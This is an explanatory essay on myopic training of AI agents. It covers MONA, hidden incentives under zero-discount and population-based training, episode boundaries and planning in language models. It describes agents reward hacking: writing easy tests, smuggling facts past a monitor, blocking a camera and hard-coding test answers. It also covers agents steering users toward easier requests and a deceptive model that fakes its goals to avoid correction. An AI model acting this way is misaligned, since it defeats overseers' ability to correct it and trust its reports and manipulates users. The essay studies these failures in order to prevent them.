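The tests resemble an instruction because they determine what counts as success at the next step. The ordinary agent learned to set itself an easier task, and stopped when the later score no longer reinforced the earlier choice. This supports the prediction for cases 1 and 2, though writing an easy test is much simpler than persuading a person to ask for something easier.

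A second experiment has the same structure. An agent summarises a loan application and then makes a decision from the summary alone. With ordinary training, the agent learned to convey a fact that the summary was supposed to leave out, because the fact improved the later decision's score, and a monitor failed to catch this. The agent did not learn to do this when trained with MONA.

### What a longer horizon did

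Both of those tasks have only two steps. For longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes towards a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into the hole and -0.01 for any other move. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to deliver one box, but an agent that first blocks the camera's view can deliver two.

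In this world, the researchers could vary how far ahead the agent looked. Under what they call M-step myopia, the agent counts only rewards from the next M steps, and the overseer's approval stands in for everything after that. A fully myopic agent with accurate approval did what the designers wanted, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents with very short horizons failed at the task and had to look further ahead to succeed. Even with large errors, at least one horizon gave good results without tampering.

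Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the original team's published data for a neural-network version of this experiment. The ordinary agent tampered with the camera 91.5% of the time and did the intended thing 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never tampered and did the intended thing 99.9% of the time. This check confirms the reported contrast but isn't an independent run. The original team later started training from a policy that already blocked the camera, and MONA training removed that behavior.

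A shorter horizon doesn't always mean a lower total reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets 91 points, the best possible result, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91. The choice that looks best immediately is also the best overall, but an agent that considers the second step chooses differently. For the same reason, they can't prove that a short horizon rules out every long hack. An agent might take the first steps of a hack because they score well in themselves, and then be close enough to the payoff to see it.

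### When approval depends on what happens

An overseer's predictions can be wrong, but replacing them with results can bring back hacking. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. A frozen model finished the task from the agent's summary, and the score for its decision became the approval for the summary. Because the frozen model wasn't learning, the agent could not coordinate with its own later self. The agent was still optimising a single step, but it learned to slant the tone of its summaries, which influenced the frozen model's decisions and therefore the agent's own score.

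A user can play the same part as the frozen model. Suppose an overseer scores each response by how content the user is a week later. The path is then

response → user's later requests → user's contentment → score

A user who has come to ask for simpler things may well be more content, and training will reinforce whichever responses led to that. This can happen without the overseer intending or noticing it. Training with a simulated user doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can learn to influence the simulation, and some of what works there may work on people.

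Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| Source of the approval | What the agent can gain from |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Steps that would help the overseer's own plan |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Steps whose usefulness the overseer can see |
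| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | Steps that the predictor expects to score well, including hacks that nobody points out |
| The overseer actually finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | Nudging the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Everything that ordinary training would reward |

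Their main experiments use the second method. Methods further down the table let the agent gain more by influencing the user. A model that predicts satisfaction may look like the second or third method, but if developers keep fitting it to how users later behaved, its scores will reflect the outcomes that the approval was meant to exclude. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah specifically warn against scoring single steps by working backwards from results.

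Developers would probably have to train a model to give the approval, because people can't rate every step. Heath tried this on the grid. The approval was the difference between the outputs of two simple classifiers, one predicting whether a move belonged to intended behaviour and the other whether it belonged to a hack. The best agent never tampered, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that mostly fails has few chances to hack. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath acknowledges that the approval may have been too weak to teach the agent anything.

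### Flattery stays and surprising plans go

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. Their example is an assistant that chooses responses to match the user's beliefs instead of the truth (case 4). In the coding task, some agents wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. Only the score's penalty for long programs kept this from being a worthwhile strategy.

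The MONA paper defends this tradeoff because single steps are easier to evaluate and can do less damage. It proposes combining MONA with scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. This defence seems weaker when the concern is influence on users rather than tampering with cameras. A hundred slightly flattering replies can change what a person asks for, even if each is harmless by itself and the agent never aimed at the change. An overseer who reviews one reply at a time may see nothing to object to.

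The other main drawback is that the agent misses good plans that nobody would have approved in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move would not have rewarded it. A MONA agent can still do better than its overseer, partly because judging a plan is easier than thinking of it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of letting some expert take over after the current action, the agent does at least as well as the expert, whereas perfect imitation would only match the expert.

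In the previous section's tutoring example, a strictly per-step agent gives the pupil the answer because that scores better at once. A MONA agent may teach instead, provided the overseer recognises good teaching and gives enough approval for it. It may also avoid manipulating the pupil if the overseer recognises manipulation. Unlike a discount factor, an overseer can at least try to distinguish teaching from manipulation. But an unusual way of teaching that the overseer doesn't understand will go unrewarded, even if pupils would have learned more from it.

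In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They expected that developers could notice and correct reward hacking, and Shah remarked in the comments that there was little serious hacking to prevent. That has changed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) finds that AI agents often hard-code solutions to the automated tests that check their work or exploit the tests themselves, sometimes despite instructions not to. But MONA doesn't help when an agent hard-codes a solution in a single step.

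### Richard Ngo's objection

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also warn that their method comes with no guarantee, because an agent might have goals other than its reward and choose a present action that commits its later selves to them. They trace this concern largely to discussions such as Richard Ngo's 2020 critique of myopic training. Ngo mainly argued that myopic training on far-sighted approval makes reinforcement learning much harder and has no clear safety benefit.

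Training on approval is harder because the overseer has to know in advance what will work. AlphaGo's developers only had to recognise a won game to train it in the ordinary way, but to train it on approval they would have needed to understand the merits of each move. When an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can wait and reward it if a good reply arrives, while an overseer giving approval has to judge the email straight away.

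The argument that little is gained uses the optimal Q-function, which gives the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent that maximises this quantity one step at a time behaves exactly like an ordinary far-sighted agent. Ngo pointed out that the reverse also holds. Any approval function M is the optimal Q-function of some reward function, namely

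R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the situation that follows and a′ is an action available in it. Take case 1 with no discounting, and let M be the plain scores of 0.9 and 0.8. The best scores at the next step are 0.5 and 1.0. The reward for the plain answer is then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and for the steering answer it is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. A far-sighted agent collects 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 from the plain answer and −0.2 + 1.0 = 0.8 from the steering one, so it answers plainly, just like the myopic agent. In principle, then, a far-sighted agent can have the same incentives as a myopic one.

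The equivalence is correct, but it requires a reward that subtracts from each response's score whatever the agent will gain from the next request. An ordinary developer who adds up satisfaction scores isn't using such a reward. In the coding experiment, both agents received the same unconverted scores and learned different things. The equivalence also assumes the agent can't tamper with the training process. Ngo accepted that myopic and ordinary agents could differ if tampering were possible, but thought an agent was unlikely to discover it by accident.

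Ngo thought manipulation of the overseer was more likely, and argued that myopia would not prevent it. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and an overseer rates the first paragraph by predicting the rest. If the planned novel contains propaganda and the overseer predicts it in enough detail to judge the book, the predicted propaganda can influence the overseer. If the overseer can't predict in such detail, the agent can't learn good plans that depend on detail. For example, to approve of making a particular bolt for a rocket, the overseer must know that the rocket will need it.

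Shah, who later became the senior author of the MONA paper, replied that someone has to predict an action's long-term effects, because nobody can wait a hundred years to reward it, and that we can't yet trust the agent to make those predictions. Shah's main argument was that small mistakes in a reward can give an agent catastrophic incentives, while small mistakes in approval probably won't. For example, an agent rewarded for every berry it collects might get more berries by taking over the world, but an overseer who gives approval would see the agent trying to do this and disapprove. Ngo answered that an overseer who approves of whatever leads to more berries would teach the agent the same thing, and that the safe approval functions don't produce capable agents.

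Evan Hubinger replied differently, suggesting that an overseer could write their own answer to each question and the agent's score could be how closely its answer matches. The agent would then gain nothing from manipulative content that the overseer wouldn't have written. Ngo agreed but doubted that agents trained this way could compete with those trained in other ways.

Shah had also suggested that the overseer could watch everything the agent did and then decide whether to approve of each action. Ngo objected that this would still reward manipulation, since an overseer whom the agent had misled by the end would approve of the steps that led there. The loan experiment supports Ngo's objection, and the MONA paper adopts the stricter rule that approval may not depend on outcomes. Ngo and Shah agreed that their main remaining disagreement was whether people can judge an action without estimating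 its consequences. People sometimes seem able to do so when the action could influence a user. For example, an overseer doesn't need to predict what the user will ask next to see that an answer blames the wrong expenses.

### Is per-step myopia easier to check?

In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger gives a separate reason to prefer per-step to per-episode myopia. An agent with per-episode myopia may plan over many steps, so an inspector has to find out whether its planning stops at the end of the episode. With per-step myopia, any optimisation over several steps is a warning sign, and Hubinger thinks detecting such optimisation is considerably easier than measuring how far it extends. Hubinger proposes having a model help inspect the agent during training and penalise non-myopic planning as soon as it appears.

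This is a conjecture about future inspection tools, and MONA complicates it. An agent may reason many steps ahead only to earn a far-sighted overseer's approval now, so an inspector would find multi-step reasoning in that agent too. The inspector would then have to work out whether the agent uses that reasoning to predict its present score or to raise later ones. M-step myopia also has the original difficulty, because the agent is allowed to plan M steps ahead and the inspector must check that it plans no further.

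### Long-range work from short-sighted agents

A short-sighted agent may also be bad at questions that take a long time to resolve. In *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal Redwood Research published in April 2026, Arun imagines a model that developers have always rewarded within about a month of its answers. It makes excellent forecasts for the next few weeks. But when it is asked in August about an election in November, it produces polished reasoning that would impress a grader today, because that earned reward on such questions in training.

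Arun splits the forecast into monthly steps. In August the model predicts its September prediction, in September it predicts its October prediction, and in October it predicts the election result. Each prediction is scored a month later, the first two against the next prediction and the last against the result. The October model does best by being accurate, so the September model does best by anticipating an accurate forecast, and the same reasoning applies to August. The method closely resembles temporal difference learning, a standard technique that trains each estimate towards the next, but Arun's main aim is to give a capable model a reason to try.

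The model has to believe that the developers will score it this way, and the developers must keep control of the scores until the end. A systematic bias can also grow from link to link, although training should penalise it at each link.

For an assistant, the more serious limit is that the forecast must not affect the outcome. Suppose a user asks the agent what they will need help with this autumn. If it predicts simple tasks, the user may plan for simple tasks and so make the prediction true. Since each score depends on what happens over the following month, the agent has a control incentive over anything that could make its forecast come true. Arun expects the problem to become much harder if the model also acts in the world between forecasts. Using the model only for forecasts would reduce the risk, but would also rule out most of what people want from an assistant.

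## Does training with a zero discount produce a myopic agent?

Setting the discount factor to zero stops training from rewarding an assistant's response for what the user asks next. The trained assistant may still steer the user, because developers chose among trained assistants in a way that favored steering or because it learned goals that extend further into the future than its rewards did.

### How zero-discount training assigns credit

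Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods. The model writes a response, and an update makes that response more or less likely depending on its return, which is the response's own score plus the discounted scores of later ones. In case 1, let p be the probability that the assistant gives the steering answer, which blames forgotten subscriptions, and suppose a single adjustable number inside the model controls p through the usual S-shaped curve. The average update to that number is then proportional to

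p(1 − p) × [(0.8 + 1.0γ) − (0.9 + 0.5γ)] = p(1 − p) × (0.5γ − 0.1)

Without discounting, the last bracket is +0.4, so training makes steering more common. With a discount factor of zero, it is −0.1, so steering becomes rarer. The response to the easy request that follows, the list of subscriptions, still earns a score of 1.0, but this score reinforces only that response.

The user still reacts to the steering answer in the same way, and two responses that include it still earn more in total. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call this kind of incentive "hidden". In their terms, an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner may still fail to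 pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

The "distributional shift" in their title is a change in the data a system receives, and it is "auto-induced" when the system's own behaviour causes it. Such a change can be welcome, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions alters its own data by preventing crashes. Krueger and colleagues worry about developers who don't know that their training method is hiding an incentive and then reveal it by changing the method in a way that looks harmless.

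### A game against one's past self

Krueger and colleagues built a simple test to find out which training methods keep the incentive hidden. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the other player is the agent itself one step earlier. Its reward depends on both its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
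|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's reward by 1/2 now and lowers it by 1 at the next step, regardless of what the agent did before. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile at any discount factor above 0.5. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −1/2. Cooperation corresponds to steering in case 1, because the agent gives up some reward now to be in a better position later. An agent trained with a zero discount should defect, and it passes the test if it does.

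Plain policy-gradient learners passed. Their single parameter set the probability of defecting, and with a zero discount they almost always learned to defect.

The researchers then added population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners side by side. After each interval of a few steps, it overwrites the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and slightly varies the settings. Each learner still trained with a zero discount, in what is called the inner loop. The copying formed an outer loop, which ranked learners only by their reward on the last step of the interval.

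Many of these learners came to cooperate. They did so more often when the population was larger (sizes ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners) and the intervals were shorter. A larger population is more likely to include a learner that happens to cooperate a lot, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

The same thing happened in a prediction task. The learner had to guess two random numbers, and the best guess for each was 0. Guessing above 0.5 for one made the other perfectly predictable at the next step. Under ordinary training the learner kept to the best immediate guess, but under population-based training with large populations it often learned to make one guess worse to improve a later one.

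### Two ways the incentive came back

The outer loop can reward cooperation because it evaluates results over a longer time than the inner loop does. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with a second policy-gradient learner, which adjusted the agents to increase their total reward over the last T steps. The agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1.

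Under population-based training, however, agents cooperated even when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated one step ago, so it is receiving the benefit of its own earlier choice. When the outer loop compares agents, steady cooperators have a reward of 0 and steady defectors have −1/2. An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting gets 1/2 once and may be copied, but after that it gets −1/2. Selection therefore favours cooperators even though each comparison uses only one reward.

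Correlation between an agent's past and current actions can have this effect without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. At a zero discount, each estimate is the average immediate reward for that action. If cooperation and defection preceded each action equally often, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But the agent's own behavior determines which action came before. When it switches to defecting, the first defection earns 1/2 and each later one −1/2, which lowers the estimate for defecting. When it switches back, the first cooperation earns −1 and each later one 0, which raises the estimate for cooperating. The two estimates can therefore stay almost equal, with the agent repeatedly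 returning to cooperation.

In three of the five runs shown in the paper's main text, the Q-learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. This result is fragile, since only 10 of 30 runs ended this way, and all 10 needed a special start. The agent was given one invented memory of a bad result from defecting, and its first step was treated as if it followed cooperation. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect. Once the habit of cooperating had formed, though, it persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

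The correlation is probably less dangerous for an assistant, which reads the request it is answering, than for these agents, which could not observe their own previous choice. If training compares several responses to the same request from the same user, all start from the same position, and none gets credit for an easy request that an earlier response brought about. The problem could return if training compares responses across different users, because a user whose expectations the assistant has already lowered may give high ratings for reasons that don't show in the request. Training would then reinforce whatever the assistant habitually does with such users.

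### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and they swap copies as often as every step. A learner that cooperates then helps whichever learner takes over its copy, which puts the cooperator at a disadvantage because the outer loop compares learners with one another.

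In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain training, except in a population of 10 learners with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped Q-learners from ever settling on cooperation.

It failed in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article always increases that type of user's interest in its topic, and users become more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interests them. Because some change in the users is inevitable, the experiment measured whether population-based training made it larger.

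Selecting among 20 recommenders for accuracy every ten steps made predictions improve faster, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. Compared with ordinary recommenders of the same accuracy, those in the selected populations changed users more when they were above 60% accuracy and less when they were below it.

Context swapping made no noticeable difference to how much the selected recommenders changed their users. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting, because the copies of the user population diverge and a recommender that has adapted to one copy may do badly in another.

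### Choosing between versions of an assistant

A developer who trains several versions of an assistant and keeps the most successful one is running an outer loop by hand. Suppose two versions have both had zero-discount training, but by an accident of their training data, one gives the plain answer in case 1 and the other gives the steering answer. The developer assigns each version a separate group of users and compares average satisfaction over both requests. As with the grader who waits for the second request, the averages are 0.7 for the plain version and 0.9 for the steering one, so the developer keeps the steering version. This comparison rewards making the second request easier, even though no training update did. Choosing by retention or repeat use has the same effect if users who get easy successes come back more often. The developers of the production chatbot in *CharacterFlywheel*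 thought it unsafe to optimise directly for a prediction that users would keep chatting. Picking the release with the best retention would also favour versions that keep users chatting, only at a later stage.

With context swapping, the two versions would exchange users after every response. The plain version would then answer the easy requests that steering produced and average (0.9 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.95. The steering version would get the hard ones and average (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65. Swapping works for an effect that shows up in the next request. If users change slowly over months, the developer would have to keep swapping them for months, and the news simulation result suggests that this may not be enough once the groups of users differ.

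The strength of this pressure is uncertain. *Non-myopia stories* describes engineers' adjustments to a training set-up as a weak form of outer loop that chooses among few candidates, and leaves open whether it selects strongly enough to matter. Choosing the best of eight versions supplies only three bits of selection, equivalent to three yes-or-no decisions. That is enough to choose a version that already steers over one that doesn't, but too little to build an elaborate strategy from nothing. Developers also repeat the choice with every release, usually starting from the previous winner.

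### What the trained model comes to want

Even if the developers avoid outer loops entirely, the model could still acquire goals about later requests, because training shapes its behaviour directly and its goals only indirectly. For example, it could acquire such goals by imitating people, as described earlier, since zero-discount training of an assistant usually starts from a model that has already learned to continue human writing.

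Training may also produce long-term goals because they can be simpler than short-term ones. *Non-myopia stories* describes an AI that collects stamps and gets a reward each evening for that day's stamps. The goal "maximise stamps indefinitely" is simpler than "maximise stamps until 11:59 pm today" because it needs no end date. If training tends to find simple goals, the AI may learn the first one. An assistant might similarly learn "keep users satisfied" instead of "satisfy the user with this response".

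Zero-discount training discourages such a goal only when acting on it lowers the immediate score. In case 1, an assistant whose goal is lasting satisfaction gives the steering answer, scores 0.8 instead of the 0.9 available, and becomes less likely to give that answer again. But suppose it finds another answer that scores 0.9, like the plain one, and also leads to an easier request. Training then favors neither answer, so a preference for the new one can survive. A capable assistant can word an equally good answer in many ways, so there may be many such ties.

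A present score can also depend on a forecast. *Non-myopia stories* describes an AI that adds features to a program and a human judge who rates each feature by estimating how many new users it will bring. The AI learns to make the same estimate and to pick features that increase it. It might then want either a high rating or more users, and both goals lead to the same choices as long as the judge estimates accurately. Only wanting more users gives the AI a reason to keep influencing users after the judge has rated the feature.

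The most elaborate route, which the post credits to Evan Hubinger, involves deception. Suppose the stamp collector has come to want only blue stamps. It passes up other colours, so it collects fewer stamps and training keeps correcting it. If it cared about blue stamps in the distant future and understood how training worked, it would collect every colour now so that training wouldn't change its goal. Lengthening its horizon would increase its reward today, so even myopic training could favour that change. The argument requires that the model already has a wrong goal and knows the goal is wrong, and that training can extend the model's horizon more easily than it can correct the goal.

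Finally, a model with purely short-term goals may act for the future because someone offers it something it wants now. For example, a person could offer the stamp collector stamps today in exchange for arranging a payment tomorrow. The model might also cooperate with its later copies without such an offer, by reasoning about how similar they are to it.

Commenters on the post disagreed about whether training produces anything that should be called a goal. One argued that the stamp collector would be a collection of behaviours that had earned stamps in the past, and need not evaluate the results of its actions. Another replied that a system that plans can respond to a new situation before any reward arrives, so training would come to favour planners. If the first commenter is right, an assistant could still have a habit of steering its user, but it would be less likely to invent new ways to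 do it. There was little evidence either way. When one participant remarked that nobody had shown non-myopic behaviour without an outer loop, the only counterexample anyone raised was the Q-learner of Krueger and colleagues.

### Testing language models for myopia

In *Steering Behaviour* (2022), Evan R. Murphy and a co-author tried to test language models directly for non-myopia. They used more than 1,000 prompts that told a model to choose with equal probability between option A, and option B, one of which was harmless while the other contained insults or false claims. They then measured how likely the model's next token was to be "A" or "B". Neither letter is offensive, so they reasoned that a model which avoided the toxic option's letter must be looking ahead to what it would have to write afterwards.

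Three of the four InstructGPT models tested, which OpenAI had trained on whole responses, tended to avoid the toxic option. The original GPT-3 models, trained only to predict the next token, chose it about 50% of the time. But the researchers realised that a myopic model could behave like the InstructGPT models if it had simply learned to avoid any letter next to offensive text in the prompt. They planned a second experiment to compare prompts in which the model would have to repeat the chosen option with prompts in which it could stop after the letter. Stronger avoidance when the model had to repeat the option would suggest that it was taking later tokens into account.

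A commenter doubted that even this would work. If a prompt opens by describing an assistant that never says anything offensive, a model that merely predicts well will avoid the letter that leads to an insult, because such an assistant would. Training on whole responses could teach a model to act as though every prompt opened that way. The commenter saw no reason to call the prompted model's behaviour myopic and the trained model's non-myopic.

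The same difficulty affects a proposal to test language models with the game against one's past self. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* (2023) favours training a model on the game with a zero discount over explaining the game in a prompt, because the results of prompting would probably depend heavily on the wording. If the model cooperates despite this training, the paper would count that as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. However, a model may cooperate because people in its training text cooperate. It may also recognise the game, since the original paper is probably in its training data. One suggested remedy is to run the test in an invented language, far from anything the model could imitate.

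### Planning ahead within a response

Researchers know more about whether language models plan within a single text. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained models whose internal computation was myopic in one sense. A language model can use its computation at one token when processing any later token, and ordinary training adjusts that computation to reduce the errors at every token that uses it. Wu and colleagues prevented errors at later tokens from influencing earlier computation, so training adjusted the computation at each token only to predict the next token.

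On an artificial task that required the model to prepare results in advance, the ordinary model's error was close to zero, while the myopic model did only slightly better than always answering zero. Myopic training made little difference on real text. A small GPT-2 model reached a prediction error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model that could see only the current token. Most of the computation that helped predict later tokens evidently helped predict the next one too. However, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports the same trend from informal experiments with models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

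Larger models also pick words in advance. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* discusses a couplet in which Claude follows "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line that ends in "rabbit". The company's researchers found that the model had already represented "rabbit" at the line break before the second line. When they altered this representation, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the words leading up to it.

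This ability varies a good deal between models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied open Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to anticipate "accountant" to correctly write "an" next. The 14-billion-parameter model usually got this right, and it did worse when the researchers switched off its internal features for "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". In couplets, the larger models carried the required rhyme forward from the first line, but they rarely built the second line toward a particular word.

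Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that three families of models held information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used the information from that position. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined models' written-out reasoning and could usually recover the next two tokens from a model's internal state, but could recover later tokens only in tasks with a regular pattern. These open models are much smaller than the leading ones, so their limits are weak evidence of what a current assistant can do. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage planning, because the model has to continue from its own earlier words, including its mistakes, whereas in ordinary text prediction it always trains on the correct earlier words.

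None of this planning requires an objective that extends to the user's next request. The model works out that "accountant" is coming so that it can choose correctly between "a" and "an" now. A commenter on Murphy's post had offered the same kind of example as evidence that GPT-3 was not myopic, and the researchers replied that the model was still only improving its present prediction. Planning a whole line goes further, since the model may choose an early word for the sake of a later one. But if each step is a whole response, both words belong to the same step and contribute to the same score. Zero-discount training then rewards the model for planning to the end of its response, but not for anything the user does afterwards.

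A model that only predicts a fixed text still gains nothing by making the rest of that text easier to predict. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that this reasoning weakens when developers train on text that earlier models wrote or influenced. The reasoning fails when a user reads the response and replies.

An experiment on influence over later instructions would therefore have to test whether the assistant's choice of response depends on the request that follows. It could offer the assistant pairs of answers that score equally well now but lead to requests of different difficulty, and check whether it consistently prefers the answer that leads to the easier request. Since the assistant may favour an answer for its style, the experiment would also have to vary which one leads to the easier request without changing the answers. If the assistant's preference followed the easier request,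 this would be evidence that it gives weight to what comes after its response, whatever discount factor its developers had used.

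## What does per-episode myopia rule out, and where does an episode end?

In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger suggests that even ordinary reinforcement learning probably needs per-episode myopia, since an agent that cared about other episodes might act deceptively in some episodes to make sure its developers deploy it. How well per-episode myopia protects a user's later instructions depends on how many of those instructions fall within one episode.

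### One instruction or ten

Suppose each episode holds a single instruction. In case 1, the request for a monthly plan belongs to the next episode, so the agent compares 0.9 with 0.8 and gives the plain explanation. In case 2, the leading question and the single total belong to the same episode, so the agent compares 1.0 with 0.6 and narrows the request. In case 3, it sends the cheerful progress reports because 0.76 is higher than 0.63. Case 4 is unchanged.

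Unlike an agent that considers only its present step, an agent with per-episode myopia has incentives to narrow a request and to prevent its withdrawal. It also has a reason to ask which bank accounts to include, because the better table that results later in the episode counts.

Now suppose the episode holds ten instructions and the agent doesn't discount. Steering in the first answer costs 0.1 and raises each of the nine later scores from 0.5 to 1.0:

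plain: 0.9 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.4

steering: 0.8 + 9 × 1.0 = 9.8

Steering gains 4.4, compared with 0.4 when the episode held two instructions. It would still gain 0.4 at the ninth instruction and would lose 0.1 only at the tenth. The agent would even accept a score of 0 on its first answer to get the easier requests, because its total would be 9.0 instead of 5.4.

The influence doesn't have to be large or lasting, either. If steering lowers the current score by 0.1, it still raises the episode's total as long as it raises each of nine later scores by slightly more than 0.011. An overseer might notice that a user has given up on budgeting, but probably not that their requests have become one percent easier. A gain that starts at 0.5 and halves with each request still adds up to about 1.0 over the nine requests, for a net gain of about 0.9.

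Short episodes avoid this but give the agent no reason to leave things in good order. The agent would press the button described earlier, which gives +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. Similarly, an assistant might build a spreadsheet that shows the right total today but is hard to update later.

### Two concepts of an episode

Developers may also be wrong about how long their episodes are. Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two concepts of an episode in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later.

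The "incentivized episode" is the period after an action over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimise. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this period can't exceed six months, because no update reflected a consequence that took longer to arrive. It may be much shorter. The "intuitive episode" is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or one user's conversation with a chatbot, that developers call an episode and give reward for when it ends.

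The intuitive episode can differ from the incentivized one, because training pressure doesn't always stop where a natural unit ends. The two are easy to confuse when the reward arrives at the end of the unit, the environment resets, and the model has no obvious way to affect the next round. In Carlsmith's example, an agent can take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If we call each day an episode, we might assume that training teaches the agent to take the point. Krueger and colleagues found that plain policy-gradient training does teach this in such games, but their Q-learning and population-based experiments sometimes produced cooperation instead, so calling each step an episode isn't enough to predict the result.

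Carlsmith isn't sure that even the plain method is always safe. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that yesterday's agent gave it something. It then expects 6 points from taking and 5 from giving. If yesterday's agent did give, it gets 11 from taking or 10 from giving. If training strengthens behaviour in proportion to how far the reward exceeds expectations, it may, at least at first, strengthen whatever policy tends to produce these high-reward days. Carlsmith would want to work through a particular training process before ruling this out, and also recommends experiments.

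This mistake could arise in ordinary assistant training. Suppose the developers treat each conversation as an episode and clear the assistant's context between conversations, but score each conversation partly on whether the user comes back within a week. The incentivized episode then lasts a week. If users come back more often when their requests have been going well, training can reinforce a reply because it makes the next few requests easier.

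### Short rewards and long aims

Even if the developers get the boundary right, it limits only what training directly rewards. A model can still learn a goal that extends past the episode, like the stamp collector in the previous section, whose simpler goal had no end date. Carlsmith also describes a case where a long-term goal earns more reward than a short-term one. A company wants a model that pursues profit over many years, so it rewards each action immediately, based on how much the action seems to help. If the raters judge well enough, the policy with the best ratings may be one that really pursues long-term profit.

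Much safety training already has this form. Carlsmith points out elsewhere in the report that developers train chatbots to be harmless in short conversations, yet want them to refuse to help build a bomb that won't go off for ten years. A model with per-episode myopia could also refuse, because refusals score well now. But developers who want the model to really care what happens to people in ten years are trying to make it less myopic. A model that acquires a similar concern for its user's future satisfaction has a reason to influence what that user later asks for.

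A score that includes an accurate forecast of later results can reward steering the user just as the results themselves would. But Carlsmith's incentivized episode includes only consequences that influence training after they have happened, not predicted ones. Training can therefore still reward steering when the incentivized episode is a single reply.

### Rewarding a reply for what follows

Some researchers deliberately reward replies for their effect on later turns. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that the usual training on ratings of single replies makes assistants guess when they should ask. In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model assumed the user also wanted everything in lower case and common words removed, and its code was wrong. A second reply instead asked what the user needed. A helpfulness rating favoured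 the code, and a correctness score gave the question zero, the same as the wrong code, because the question contained no code to test.

CollabLLM scores a reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation, with a language model playing a user who has a hidden goal. The reply gets the expected score of the conversations that follow from it. Wu and colleagues used this method to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to help with documents, code and mathematics problems. On average, one trained version did 18.5% better at these tasks than the same model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions. On the mathematics problems, for instance, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. In the document task, rewards that covered the next one to three turns worked better than rewards for the immediate reply alone.

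In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". The trained model sometimes asks for clarification it doesn't need. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it directly answered only 72% of clear questions, down from 90%.

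This is good evidence that assistants benefit from credit for later turns, but not that they need a long episode to get it, since an overseer could approve of a sensible question immediately, as in MONA. CollabLLM's method also resembles the second-riskiest source of approval on Farquhar and colleagues' list, because it reinforces anything that works on a simulated user.

### Clarifying a request or lowering it

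A reward for later turns can encourage an assistant to find out what the user wants, or to get the user to want less. Which of these raises the reward depends on what the reward measures at the end.

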